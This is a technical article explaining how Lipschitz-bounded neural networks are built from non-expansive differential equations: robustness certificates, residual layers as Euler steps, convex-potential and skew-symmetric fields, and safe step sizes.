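# Lipschitz neural networks designed as stable dynamical systems

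## What a Lipschitz bound promises and how a network resembles a differential equation

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output by passing it through a sequence of simpler functions called layers. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training puts no useful limit on how much a small change in the input can change the output. As a result, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains, perturbations too faint to see on a display can change the class that a great many trained networks predict. Researchers call the perturbed inputs adversarial examples.

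A Lipschitz neural network has a known upper bound on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input. One family of designs builds this bound into the architecture by using layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, whatever values the weights take. To find such layers, designers choose a differential equation whose solutions never move farther apart and have each layer compute one small step forward in time.

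### The Lipschitz constant and the product rule

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. If K is at most 1, the function is 1-Lipschitz, or non-expansive: no two outputs lie further apart than the inputs they came from.

For a linear layer f(x) = Wx + b, the offset b cancels in the difference f(x) − f(y), leaving W(x − y). The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. This is W's largest singular value, or spectral norm, written ‖W‖₂. Between linear layers, most networks apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry. A common one is ReLU, max(0, x), which has constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the S-shaped sigmoid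 function has constant 1/4, where earlier work had reported 1.

The Lipschitz constant also matters outside classification. In *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) consider a measuring device that multiplies an unknown pair of numbers by a matrix with 1.25 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which has eigenvalues 2.25 and 0.25. Inverting the matrix exactly divides the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so noise in the direction with eigenvalue 0.25 becomes four times larger. With 1.01 on the diagonal, the noise can grow by a factor of 100. A reconstruction network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot amplify noise this much, but it can only approximate the exact inverse.

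To bound a whole network, apply the definition one layer at a time. If g follows f, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) · ‖x − y‖,

with Lip(·) standing for the Lipschitz constant. The constant of a chain of layers is therefore at most the product of the layers' constants, and a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. The product is an upper bound and can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the rule gives 4, yet together they leave every input where it was and the true constant is 1.

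### From a margin to a certificate

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let f be the function that computes the scores, K its Lipschitz constant, and m the margin: the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. Now perturb the input x by a vector δ of length ε. Let a be the resulting change in the score of the predicted class and b the change in the score of some rival class. The lead over that rival was at least m before the perturbation. Afterwards it is at least

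m + a − b ≥ m − (|a| + |b|).

Both a and b are entries of the vector f(x + δ) − f(x), whose length is at most Kε, and so a² + b² ≤ K²ε². Under this constraint the sum |a| + |b| is largest when both terms equal Kε/√2, which makes the sum √2·Kε. The lead stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, for every perturbation with

ε < m / (√2·K).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this certificate by the same argument. Some texts give the smaller radius m/(2K). Ehrhardt and colleagues, for example, bound each score separately by Kε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Kε. This is correct, but the radius is smaller than necessary because the argument allows both scores to change by Kε at once, when Kε bounds the Euclidean length of their combined change. For a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.5, the two formulas certify radii of about 0.35 and 0.25.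 The constant 2 is correct when distance means the largest change in any single entry. Brau and colleagues state the general rule for p-norms, where p = 2 is Euclidean distance and p = ∞ is the largest entry. The constant is 2^(1/q) with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which gives √2 for p = 2 and 2 for p = ∞.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin m to the Lipschitz constant K. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both m and K by ten and leaves the radius unchanged, so most designers fix K at 1 and train the network to enlarge the margins. Once K is known, computing a certificate takes a single evaluation of the network. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so if the network confidently misreads an image, it also misreads everything within the radius.

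A linear last layer allows a tighter certificate. Let wᵢ be the weights that produce score i, w_y those of the predicted class, and K′ the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. The predicted class's lead over class i then has a Lipschitz constant of at most K′·‖w_y − wᵢ‖, which never exceeds √2·K′·‖W‖₂. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments, which show how weak a certificate can be when training doesn't control K. In a small convolutional network after ordinary training, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. An attack algorithm needed perturbations with a median length of 0.97 to change the predictions, about 80 times the median certified radius. They then trained the same architecture with a loss that added an amount proportional to the bound to every rival class's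 score. The factor of 40 fell to 1.4, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Much of the product rule's looseness thus comes from the weights that ordinary training finds, and constraining those weights removes most of it.

### The residual layer as a time step

Very deep networks became practical with the residual network, or ResNet, which He and colleagues introduced in 2016. A residual layer has the form

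xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Fₖ(xₖ).

The layer learns only a correction Fₖ and adds it to its input, which a so-called skip connection carries past unchanged.

A differential equation dx/dt = X(t, x) assigns a velocity to every point x at every time t; the function X is its vector field. The flow of the equation over a time T maps each starting point x₀ to the point reached by following these velocities for that time. For the field X(x) = −x, the flow multiplies every starting point by e^(−T). If the vector field is Lipschitz in x, each starting point has exactly one solution. Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down his inequality in an 1864 study of Fourier series, as Brau and colleagues recount, and applied it to differential equations about a decade later.

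Few equations have a solution one can write down, so in practice one computes it in steps. Over a short time h,

x(t + h) = x(t) + h·X(t, x(t)) + an error of order h².

Dropping the error gives the explicit Euler step, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h·X(tₖ, xₖ). With Fₖ = h·X(tₖ, ·), this step is the residual layer. Depth corresponds to time, and the vector field changes over time because each layer has its own weights.

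The designers of ResNets wanted to make very deep networks trainable, as Ehrhardt and colleagues note, and did not start from this analogy. Weinan E proposed starting from the equation in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017). E treated training as a control problem, in which one steers a continuous system so that its flow fits the data, and ordinary deep networks as one discretisation among many. A designer who accepts this view can change the time-stepping scheme, or impose a structure on the equation and let the network inherit it. In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2019, first circulated in 2017), Haber and Ruthotto wrote the step size h into the residual layer and tied the stability of the network to that of the equation. Small differences that grow under the equation also grow through the layers, but when the equation does not amplify them, a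 small enough step limits their growth in the network too.

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps. In their neural ODE, a neural network supplies the vector field and a standard numerical solver with adaptive step sizes computes the output. Its error rate on the MNIST handwritten digits was 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many weights. A neural ODE can still be sensitive to its input, because if its vector field has Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two solutions can grow by a factor of e^(LT) over a time T.

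According to *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022), adding layers to a ResNet does not close the gap between the network and the differential equation it resembles if the corrections change abruptly from one layer to the next. This does little harm to a Lipschitz bound. The bound requires every step to be non-expansive at the size the network actually takes, and one can prove that for the layer itself, even if the network does not track the exact solution.

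### Why the skip connection spoils the usual bound

For a residual layer, the textbook estimate starts from the triangle inequality:

‖x + F(x) − y − F(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + Lip(F)) · ‖x − y‖.

*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) bounds residual networks in this way, multiplying the factors over all layers. The skip connection contributes a 1 to each factor however small the correction is, so the product can become very large. For 100 layers whose corrections have a Lipschitz constant of only 0.1, it is 1.1^100, about 13,800. With that value of K, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of just 0.0005. Smaller steps do not help. If 1,000 layers with constant 0.01 cover the same stretch of time, the product is about 21,000, and as the steps shrink further it approaches e^10, about 22,000, the factor e^(LT) of the continuous equation.

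For a residual layer x + F(x), 1 + Lip(F) is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because it uses the size of the correction F and ignores its direction. If F(x) = 0.1x, the layer multiplies distances by 1.1 and the bound is exact. If F(x) = −0.1x, Lip(F) is still 0.1, but the layer multiplies distances by 0.9. The bound for 100 layers is about 13,800 in both cases, although layers of the second kind shrink distances to about 0.00003 of what they were. *LipsFormer* (2023), a design for image-processing transformers, treats the bound as exact and wrongly concludes that every residual block expands distances. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) calls the bound loose for residual blocks and makes the correction linear, so that the layer becomes a single matrix whose spectral norm one can compute.

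The differential equation suggests another remedy, which keeps the correction nonlinear and restricts its form. What matters is whether the vector field pushes neighbouring points apart, a property one can read off the symmetric part of its matrix of first derivatives, and a strong field may well pass that test. A simple case is the one-dimensional layer

x − τ·max(0, x).

The layer's slope is 1 for negative x and 1 − τ for positive x. For any τ between 0 and 2, both slopes lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. At τ = 0.1, the correction has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, as in the earlier example, but 100 of these layers have a combined bound of 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses the general version, x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ is ReLU and Wᵀ is the transpose of W. This layer is one explicit Euler step down the gradient of a convex function,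 and it is 1-Lipschitz for every W and b as long as τ is small enough relative to ‖W‖₂. The guarantee requires the minus sign and the same matrix in both places, so it does not extend to a generic correction with two independent matrices.

### What "stable" means

Writers on networks and differential equations use "stable" for several properties that do not imply one another. The guarantee here is non-expansion, which means that the distance between any two inputs never grows as they pass through the network. It does not depend on any special point, such as an equilibrium.

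Lyapunov stability means that solutions starting near a resting point of the equation stay near it. In the stronger, asymptotic form, they also converge to it. Distances between solutions can still grow before they shrink. In the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, every solution converges to the origin, but the one that starts at (0, 1), at distance 1 from the origin, is at distance 3.7 after one unit of time. A network that computed this flow would amplify some input changes almost fourfold. The system still passes Haber and Ruthotto's eigenvalue-based stability criterion, since both of its eigenvalues are −1. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, objected that the criterion rests on intuition and is hard to check in practice, and derived their own bounds from the distance between two solutions. Distances can also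 stay fixed without solutions converging, as in a steady rotation.

"Stable" has a third meaning, which concerns training. Training adjusts an early layer using a gradient, which the chain rule computes as a product of derivative matrices, one for each later layer. If the product explodes or vanishes, learning stalls. In 1-Lipschitz layers no derivative matrix has a spectral norm above 1, so the product cannot explode, but it can vanish. For example, 100 layers that each halve their input scale the gradient by 2^(−100). Haber and Ruthotto compared three small residual networks of ten identical layers. In the first, neighbouring points moved far apart; in the second, all points converged towards the origin; in the third, the points circled the origin and stayed roughly the same distance apart. Haber and Ruthotto regarded the second network as stable in its forward pass but badly suited to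 learning. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe a remedy that uses networks built on energy-conserving Hamiltonian systems from mechanics, whose derivative matrices have a spectral norm of at least 1. The gradient can then pass through many layers without vanishing, but this lower bound does not limit how far a change of input can move the output.

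## Choosing dynamics that do not push inputs apart

A designer can use the first derivatives of a vector field to check that its flow never pushes two points apart, without solving the differential equation.

### The distance between two solutions

Take two solutions x(t) and y(t) of dx/dt = X(t, x), and call their difference v(t) = x(t) − y(t). The squared distance is the inner product ⟨v, v⟩, so by the product rule

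d/dt ‖v‖² = 2⟨v, X(t, x) − X(t, y)⟩.

Let J(t, z) be the Jacobian of the field at the point z, the matrix of its first derivatives with respect to position. Adding up the changes in X along the straight line from y to x gives

X(t, x) − X(t, y) = ∫₀¹ J(t, y + s·v) v ds.

Every square matrix J is the sum of its symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and its skew-symmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. The skew-symmetric part drops out of the calculation, because ⟨v, Av⟩ = ⟨Aᵀv, v⟩ = −⟨Av, v⟩, and only zero equals its own negative. What remains is

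d/dt ‖v‖² = 2 ∫₀¹ ⟨v, S(t, y + s·v) v⟩ ds ≤ 2λ(t)·‖v‖²,

where λ(t) is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of S at time t, over all positions. Now multiply ‖v‖² by exp(−2∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds). By the inequality, the derivative of this product is never positive, so the product never exceeds its starting value ‖v(0)‖². Taking square roots gives

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ exp(∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds) · ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

Meunier and colleagues prove this bound and a matching lower bound, which replaces λ with a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of S. If λ(t) ≤ 0 at all times, the flow is 1-Lipschitz however long it runs. If λ(t) ≤ −c for some c > 0, the flow is contracting, and distances shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct). Neither condition limits the size of the skew-symmetric part.

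The proof needs a small change for ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. A field built from ReLU units lacks a Jacobian at some points, and the whole line segment between x and y may consist of such points. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2021) shows that the condition on the Jacobian still suffices if it holds at almost every point and the field is locally Lipschitz, as any field built from finitely many ReLU units is.

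### The one-sided Lipschitz constant and the logarithmic norm

The same condition has a form without derivatives:

⟨X(x) − X(y), x − y⟩ ≤ ν·‖x − y‖² for every pair x and y.

The smallest ν that satisfies this condition is the one-sided Lipschitz constant of the field. For a differentiable field on the whole space, it equals the largest eigenvalue of S over all points. It never exceeds the ordinary Lipschitz constant L, but it can be far smaller, and it can be negative. For example, the field −100x has L = 100 and ν = −100. Over one unit of time, the general estimate e^(LT) allows distances to grow by a factor of e^100, but they actually shrink by that factor. The one-dimensional field −x³ has no finite Lipschitz constant because its slope is unbounded, but its one-sided constant is 0, so its flow is non-expansive.

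Numerical analysts know the quantity by another name. The logarithmic norm of a matrix J is

μ(J) = lim (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above,

where I is the identity matrix. An explicit Euler step of size h has the derivative I + hJ, so μ(J) is the rate at which a very small step stretches distances. In the Euclidean case, ‖I + hJ‖² is the largest eigenvalue of

(I + hJ)ᵀ(I + hJ) = I + 2hS + h²JᵀJ.

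To first order in h, the norm is therefore 1 plus h times the largest eigenvalue of S, and μ(J) is that eigenvalue. Because μ(J) can be negative, it is not a norm, despite its name.

In *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021) trace the use of logarithmic norms in numerical analysis back to Dahlquist and Lozinskii in 1958. They also prove, for any norm, that the one-sided condition, the bound on the logarithmic norm and the exponential bound on distances are equivalent, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the symmetric part has a positive eigenvalue at even one point, some pair of solutions near that point moves apart, at least for a moment. A flow over a fixed time can still be non-expansive if later contraction offsets the growth.

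### Why the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are not enough

Haber and Ruthotto's criterion requires that no eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. Requiring the same of the symmetric part S is stricter, because no eigenvalue of J has a real part above the largest eigenvalue of S. The earlier example dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ passes the first test but fails the second. Its Jacobian J = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has −1 as its only eigenvalue, while S = [[−1, 5], [5, −1]] has eigenvalues 4 and −6. Two solutions that differ in the direction (1, 1) therefore separate initially at the rate 4.

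The flow over a time t is multiplication by the matrix

e^(−t) · [[1, 10t], [0, 1]].

At t = 1 its spectral norm is (5 + √26)/e, or about 3.72, which is close to the maximum over all times. The factor e^(−t) eventually brings the norm down, and from about t = 3.6 the flow no longer stretches anything. Replacing the 10 with a larger number c leaves the eigenvalues at −1, but the maximum grows roughly as c/e. The eigenvalues alone therefore imply no Lipschitz bound.

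The bound from the symmetric part is valid here but loose. At t = 1 it is e⁴, about 55. The flow would reach this bound only if the difference between two solutions always pointed in the direction of fastest growth, but the flow turns it away from that direction. The looseness matters less for a non-expansive design, because a field with λ ≤ 0 already has a bound of 1.

The eigenvalue test is even less reliable when the weights change with time. Haber and Ruthotto also require the weights to vary slowly, and they propose a training penalty on differences between neighbouring layers to encourage this. If the system above runs for one unit of time and the system with the transposed matrix then runs for another, every Jacobian along the way has −1 as its only eigenvalue, yet the combined flow stretches some differences by a factor of 13.8. Repeating the pair of steps multiplies the factor by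 13.8 each time. The symmetric-part condition doesn't require slow change, because it bounds the growth at each moment separately.

### What the antisymmetric layer guarantees

Haber and Ruthotto designed a layer whose eigenvalues satisfy their criterion automatically. Its equation is

dx/dt = σ(Kx + b),

where σ is an activation function such as tanh and K is skew-symmetric. To obtain K, they subtract the transpose of a freely trained matrix from the matrix itself and halve the result. The Jacobian is DK, where D is the diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of σ. If the slopes are positive, DK has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2)·K·D^(1/2). This second matrix is again skew-symmetric, so all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. By the eigenvalue criterion, differences neither grow nor decay.

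The symmetric part of DK, however, is (DK − KD)/2, and its entries are

(dᵢ − dⱼ)·Kᵢⱼ/2,

where dᵢ is the slope at unit i. It vanishes only where connected units have equal slopes. Its diagonal entries are zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero, and unless all of them are zero at least one is positive. With tanh, this happens somewhere for every K other than zero. Take two units with K = [[0, −k], [k, 0]], one unit at slope 1 and the other saturated, with a slope close to 0. Some pairs of solutions then separate at a rate of about k/2. For slopes between 0 and 1 the rate cannot exceed ‖K‖₂/2, which leaves a bound of e^(‖K‖₂T/2) over a time T. This bound improves on the general e^(LT), but it still grows with the weights and with depth.

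Haber and Ruthotto also subtract γI from K, with γ small, to stabilize the explicit Euler steps, which they describe as adding diffusion. This damping does not restore the guarantee. In the two-unit example with slopes 1 and 0, the symmetric part becomes [[−γ, −k/2], [−k/2, 0]]. Its determinant is −k²/4, so it has a positive eigenvalue for every γ.

The undamped equation does have a conserved quantity as long as the weights stay fixed. If φ is a function whose derivative is σ, and u = Kx + b, then the sum of φ(uᵢ) over all units changes at the rate ⟨σ(u), Kσ(u)⟩, which is zero because K is skew-symmetric. In the two-unit example with tanh, k = 1 and b = 0, every solution stays on a closed curve along which log cosh x₁ + log cosh x₂ is constant, so no solution grows without bound or decays to zero.

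The distance between two solutions can grow, because the time for one revolution depends on the curve. It is about 6.3 near the origin, 43 for the solution through (10, 0) and 47 for the one through (11, 0). Two points that start at (10, 0) and (11, 0), at distance 1, are on opposite sides of the origin after about six revolutions, more than 15 apart. Distances stayed roughly constant in Haber and Ruthotto's two-dimensional demonstration, which started from points within 0.5 of the origin, where the slope of tanh lies between 0.79 and 1 and the field is almost a plain rotation.

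The antisymmetric layer is therefore useful for training deep networks, but it has no Euclidean Lipschitz bound that holds for all weights. Antisymmetric recurrent networks and Hamiltonian networks build on the same idea, so they should not be assumed to have such a bound either.

### Convex potentials

In the antisymmetric layer, the slopes in D multiply K from one side only, which spoils its structure. Placing a matrix on both sides avoids this. The field

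X(x) = −Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

has the Jacobian −WᵀDW, which is symmetric. For any vector v,

⟨v, −WᵀDW v⟩ = −Σᵢ dᵢ·(Wv)ᵢ²,

and this is never positive if the slopes dᵢ are not negative. The flow is thus non-expansive for every matrix W, square or not, and for every b. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all qualify, since they never decrease. Activation functions that dip before they rise, such as GELU, do not.

This field is a special case of a general construction. A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Its second derivatives form a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue, so the steepest-descent field −∇f passes the test. Meunier and colleagues start from potentials of the form f(x) = Σᵢ φ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ), where φ is convex. The gradient of f is Wᵀσ(Wx + b), where σ = φ′. They note that, conversely, every non-decreasing Lipschitz σ comes from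 such a potential.

Convexity alone makes the flow non-expansive but does not guarantee that it contracts. For instance, wherever all the ReLU units are inactive, the field is zero and distances do not change. Ehrhardt and colleagues at one point call every convex gradient flow contractive, but their own definition (ν < 0) requires a potential that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

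A gradient field also cannot represent some motions, such as rotation. The potential falls along every solution that is not at rest, so no such solution can return to an earlier point.

### Skew-symmetric flows and their sum with a potential

The linear field X(x) = Ax with A skew-symmetric generates rotations. The symmetric part of its Jacobian is zero, so the upper and lower bounds on distances both equal the starting distance, and the flow e^(At) preserves every distance. For A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], the flow rotates the plane by the angle t.

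It would be convenient to have a nonlinear field with this property, since a network needs nonlinearity somewhere. None exists. Suppose the Jacobian of a twice differentiable field F is skew-symmetric at every point, and write Tᵢⱼₖ for the second derivative ∂ᵢ∂ⱼFₖ. The order of differentiation does not matter, so swapping the first two indices leaves T unchanged. Skew-symmetry means ∂ⱼFₖ = −∂ₖFⱼ, so swapping the last two indices reverses the sign. Alternating the two kinds of swap gives

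Tᵢⱼₖ = −Tᵢₖⱼ = −Tₖᵢⱼ = Tₖⱼᵢ = Tⱼₖᵢ = −Tⱼᵢₖ = −Tᵢⱼₖ.

Every second derivative equals its own negative, so it is zero. The field therefore has the form F(x) = Ax + c, where A is a constant skew-symmetric matrix and c is a constant vector. Meunier and colleagues give this proof but omit c.

The result rules out, for example, a rotation that is faster near its centre than at its edge. If the angular speed ω depends on the radius r, the symmetric part of the Jacobian has the eigenvalues ±r·ω′(r)/2. Points on neighbouring circles then rotate at different angular speeds, so some pairs move apart. The same happens on the closed curves of the antisymmetric layer.

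One can still combine the two kinds of field. The sum

X(x) = −∇f(x) + Ax,

with f convex and A skew-symmetric, has a Jacobian whose symmetric part comes from f alone, so its flow is non-expansive. Solutions can now spiral as they descend. But the sum does not cover all non-expansive fields, because the skew-symmetric part of its Jacobian is the same matrix A at every point. A whirl of varying speed with enough damping added is non-expansive and lies outside the family. Meunier and colleagues chose the sum because constraining the symmetric part of a general network's Jacobian is technically difficult, and they call the search for other parametrisations an open challenge.

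### Strictly contracting fields

Subtracting cx, with c positive, from any non-expansive field makes it contracting, because this lowers every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of its Jacobian by c. A potential with enough curvature also makes the field contracting. In *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022) use potentials that satisfy ⟨∇f(x) − ∇f(y), x − y⟩ ≥ m·‖x − y‖² for some positive m, so distances between solutions shrink at least as fast as e^(−mt).

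A drawback of contraction is that differences between inputs fade as they pass through the network. If the field does not change with time, the flow over one unit of time shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point. Ehrhardt and colleagues deduce that this point is an equilibrium to which every solution converges. A network that followed such a field for long enough would give nearly the same output for all inputs. If the weights differ between layers, there need not be a common equilibrium, but differences between inputs still shrink. At a contraction rate of 1, they fall to less than 0.005% of their original size over ten units of time. If all directions shrink equally, rescaling the output undoes the effect. If some directions shrink much more than others, uniform rescaling cannot restore their relative sizes.

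Celledoni and colleagues use contraction to offset expansion elsewhere. If inputs follow a field with Lipschitz constant L for a time s, and then a contracting field with rate m for a time t, the combined flow has a Lipschitz constant of at most e^(Ls − mt), so it is 1-Lipschitz whenever Ls ≤ mt. With the activation function σ(u) = max(u, u/2) and a square matrix P that preserves distances, the field −Pᵀσ(Px + p) contracts at the rate 1/2, while σ(Px + p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. To satisfy Ls ≤ mt, the contracting phase must then last at least twice as long as the other.

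One experiment compared the options on a small problem, classifying points in the plane, with ten residual layers and 100 training runs for each kind of network. With contracting fields alone, the median accuracy was 97.33% and the median total integration time, used as a measure of the network's complexity, was 19.82. Alternating contracting fields with fields of the form σ(Ax + b) gave 98% and a time of 1.84. Fields of the form σ(Ax + b) alone reached 99% with a time of 7.53. The differences in accuracy are small, and a two-dimensional problem is weak evidence about images. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a network restricted to contracting fields needs much more integration time to move points where they must go.

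### How the condition changes with the norm

A field can be non-expansive in one norm and expansive in another. For the maximum norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry in absolute value, the limit that defines the logarithmic norm works out as

μ∞(J) = the largest value, over all rows i, of Jᵢᵢ + Σ |Jᵢⱼ|, summing over j ≠ i.

Each diagonal entry must be negative enough to offset the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Consider the system dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁, dx₂/dt = 0, with Jacobian [[−1, 1], [0, 0]]. In both rows, the diagonal entry plus the absolute value of the other entry is 0, so the flow is non-expansive in the maximum norm. However, the symmetric part of the Jacobian has a positive eigenvalue of (√2 − 1)/2, about 0.21, so the flow can increase Euclidean distances. For example, the solution starting at (0, 1) approaches (1, 1), while the solution starting at the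 origin stays there. The distance between them remains 1 in the maximum norm but grows from 1 towards √2 in the Euclidean norm.

Rotations, by contrast, preserve Euclidean distances but can increase distances in the maximum norm. The matrix [[0, −1], [1, 0]] has a logarithmic norm of 0 for the Euclidean norm and 1 for the maximum norm, and an eighth of a turn takes (1, 1) to (0, √2). The guarantee for convex potentials also fails in the maximum norm. For a single active ReLU unit with W = (1, 2), the Jacobian is −[[1, 2], [2, 4]], and its first row gives a logarithmic norm of −1 + 2 = 1. A designer who wants to protect an image against a small change in every pixel therefore cannot assume that a field that is non-expansive in the Euclidean norm will also give a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm.

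Weighting the coordinates adds further freedom. The system with Jacobian [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] can expand Euclidean distances, since the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part is 4. Measuring the second coordinate in units a fifth as large turns the 10 into a 2 and lowers that eigenvalue to 0, so the flow never expands the weighted distance. Converting back to Euclidean distance introduces a factor of 5, the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight, so the flow never stretches any distance more than fivefold. At t = 1, this is much tighter than the unweighted bound of e⁴ ≈ 55 and close to the true maximum of 3.72.

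Weighted norms are most useful for recurrent models such as the firing-rate network,

dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + Bu),

where u is an input and the term −x lets each unit's activity leak away. With slopes between 0 and 1, the field contracts in the ordinary Euclidean norm if ‖W‖₂ < 1, but this asks too much. With W = −5I the field clearly contracts, although ‖W‖₂ is 5. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) replace this test with matrix inequalities in W. A solution to the inequalities supplies both a contraction rate and the weighted Euclidean norm in which it holds.

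The test is simpler for the maximum norm. With n units, checking every extreme combination of slopes would mean checking 2ⁿ matrices, but Davydov and colleagues prove in their paper on neural networks that two are enough: one with every slope at its minimum and one with every slope at its maximum. The firing-rate network therefore contracts in the maximum norm if Wᵢᵢ + Σ |Wᵢⱼ|, again summing over j ≠ i, is below 1 in every row. They find the best coordinate weights by solving a series of linear programs, which take less computation than the semidefinite programs required for the Euclidean version. However, taking absolute values discards the signs that make a rotation harmless. For the matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], the Euclidean logarithmic norm is 1, but no choice of coordinate weights brings the maximum-norm value below 2.

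### What speaks for each choice

The convex potential is the best-supported choice for a feedforward classifier with a Euclidean guarantee. It is nonlinear, its flow is non-expansive for every setting of the weights, and a small enough explicit Euler step preserves this property. However, it may shrink distances more than necessary. Meunier and colleagues suspect that the true Lipschitz constant of their networks is below the bound of 1 as a result, which would make the certified radii smaller than they could be.

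The linear skew-symmetric flow preserves distances between inputs, so it is well suited to preserving margins through many layers. It must be combined with a nonlinear component, and it needs a more careful time step because an explicit Euler step stretches distances. The sum of the convex and skew-symmetric fields allows the widest choice of motions while guaranteeing, for all weights, that inputs do not move apart, but each term needs its own kind of step. Meunier and colleagues derived this sum but built their networks from the convex term alone, since other groups had already developed layers for the skew-symmetric term.

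Strict contraction is most valuable when the network runs indefinitely, as a recurrent network does, and the effects of old disturbances should fade. In a feedforward network it is useful mainly to offset expansive layers, as Celledoni and colleagues do. The antisymmetric layer is an option when trainability matters more than a certificate. A designer who wants both has to bound its Lipschitz constant another way, for example by limiting ‖K‖₂ and the total time.

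## Turning the dynamics into layers without losing the bound

The flow of a non-expansive field never moves two points farther apart, but a network approximates the flow in finite steps, and a step can overshoot and separate points that the flow would bring together. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, warn that discretising a non-expansive flow does not always keep it non-expansive. A designer therefore has to choose the field, the time-stepping method and the step size together.

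### The safe step down a convex potential

For the potential f(x) = x²/2 on the real line, the steepest-descent field is −x, and the flow over a time h multiplies every distance by e^(−h). The explicit Euler step x − hx multiplies distances by |1 − h|. At h = 0.5, the factors are 0.61 for the flow and 0.5 for the step. At h = 1, the step sends every input to zero. For h between 1 and 2, it carries points past the origin but still brings them closer together. For h above 2, it moves them apart. At h = 3, the step doubles every distance, while the flow shrinks it to 5%.

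The same limit holds for every convex potential once the step size is measured against the smoothness constant L, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. An explicit Euler step x − h∇f(x) is 1-Lipschitz if 0 ≤ h ≤ 2/L. The proof rests on the Baillon–Haddad inequality,

⟨∇f(x) − ∇f(y), x − y⟩ ≥ (1/L)·‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖².

Convexity alone implies only that the left side is nonnegative. The inequality also implies that the flow pulls two points together strongly when the gradients at those points differ a lot.

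Ehrhardt and colleagues set its proof as an exercise, and a version of the argument goes as follows. Since the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, f(z) is at most (L/2)·‖z − x‖² above the tangent plane at x. Now fix y and consider g(z) = f(z) − ⟨∇f(y), z⟩. This function is convex with the same smoothness constant, and its gradient ∇f(z) − ∇f(y) is zero at z = y, so g has its minimum there. Moving from x to x − ∇g(x)/L lowers g by at least ‖∇g(x)‖²/(2L). Since g cannot fall below its minimum,

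g(y) ≤ g(x) − ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖²/(2L).

Adding this inequality to the version with x and y exchanged cancels the values of f and gives the Baillon–Haddad inequality.

For the Euler step, let v = x − y and d = ∇f(x) − ∇f(y). Then

‖v − hd‖² = ‖v‖² − 2h⟨d, v⟩ + h²‖d‖² ≤ ‖v‖² − h·(2/L − h)·‖d‖².

The subtracted term is nonnegative when h ≤ 2/L, which proves the theorem. Any larger step increases distances for some potential with smoothness constant L. For f(x) = Lx²/2, the step multiplies distances by |1 − hL|, which exceeds 1 when h > 2/L.

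For the field −Wᵀσ(Wx + b), the smoothness constant is at most ‖W‖₂² times the Lipschitz constant of σ, since W, σ and Wᵀ each contribute one factor. With ReLU or tanh the safe range is therefore h ≤ 2/‖W‖₂², and with the sigmoid, whose constant is 1/4, it is h ≤ 8/‖W‖₂². Meunier and colleagues take the largest step the ReLU range allows and obtain the convex potential layer,

x − (2/‖W‖₂²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

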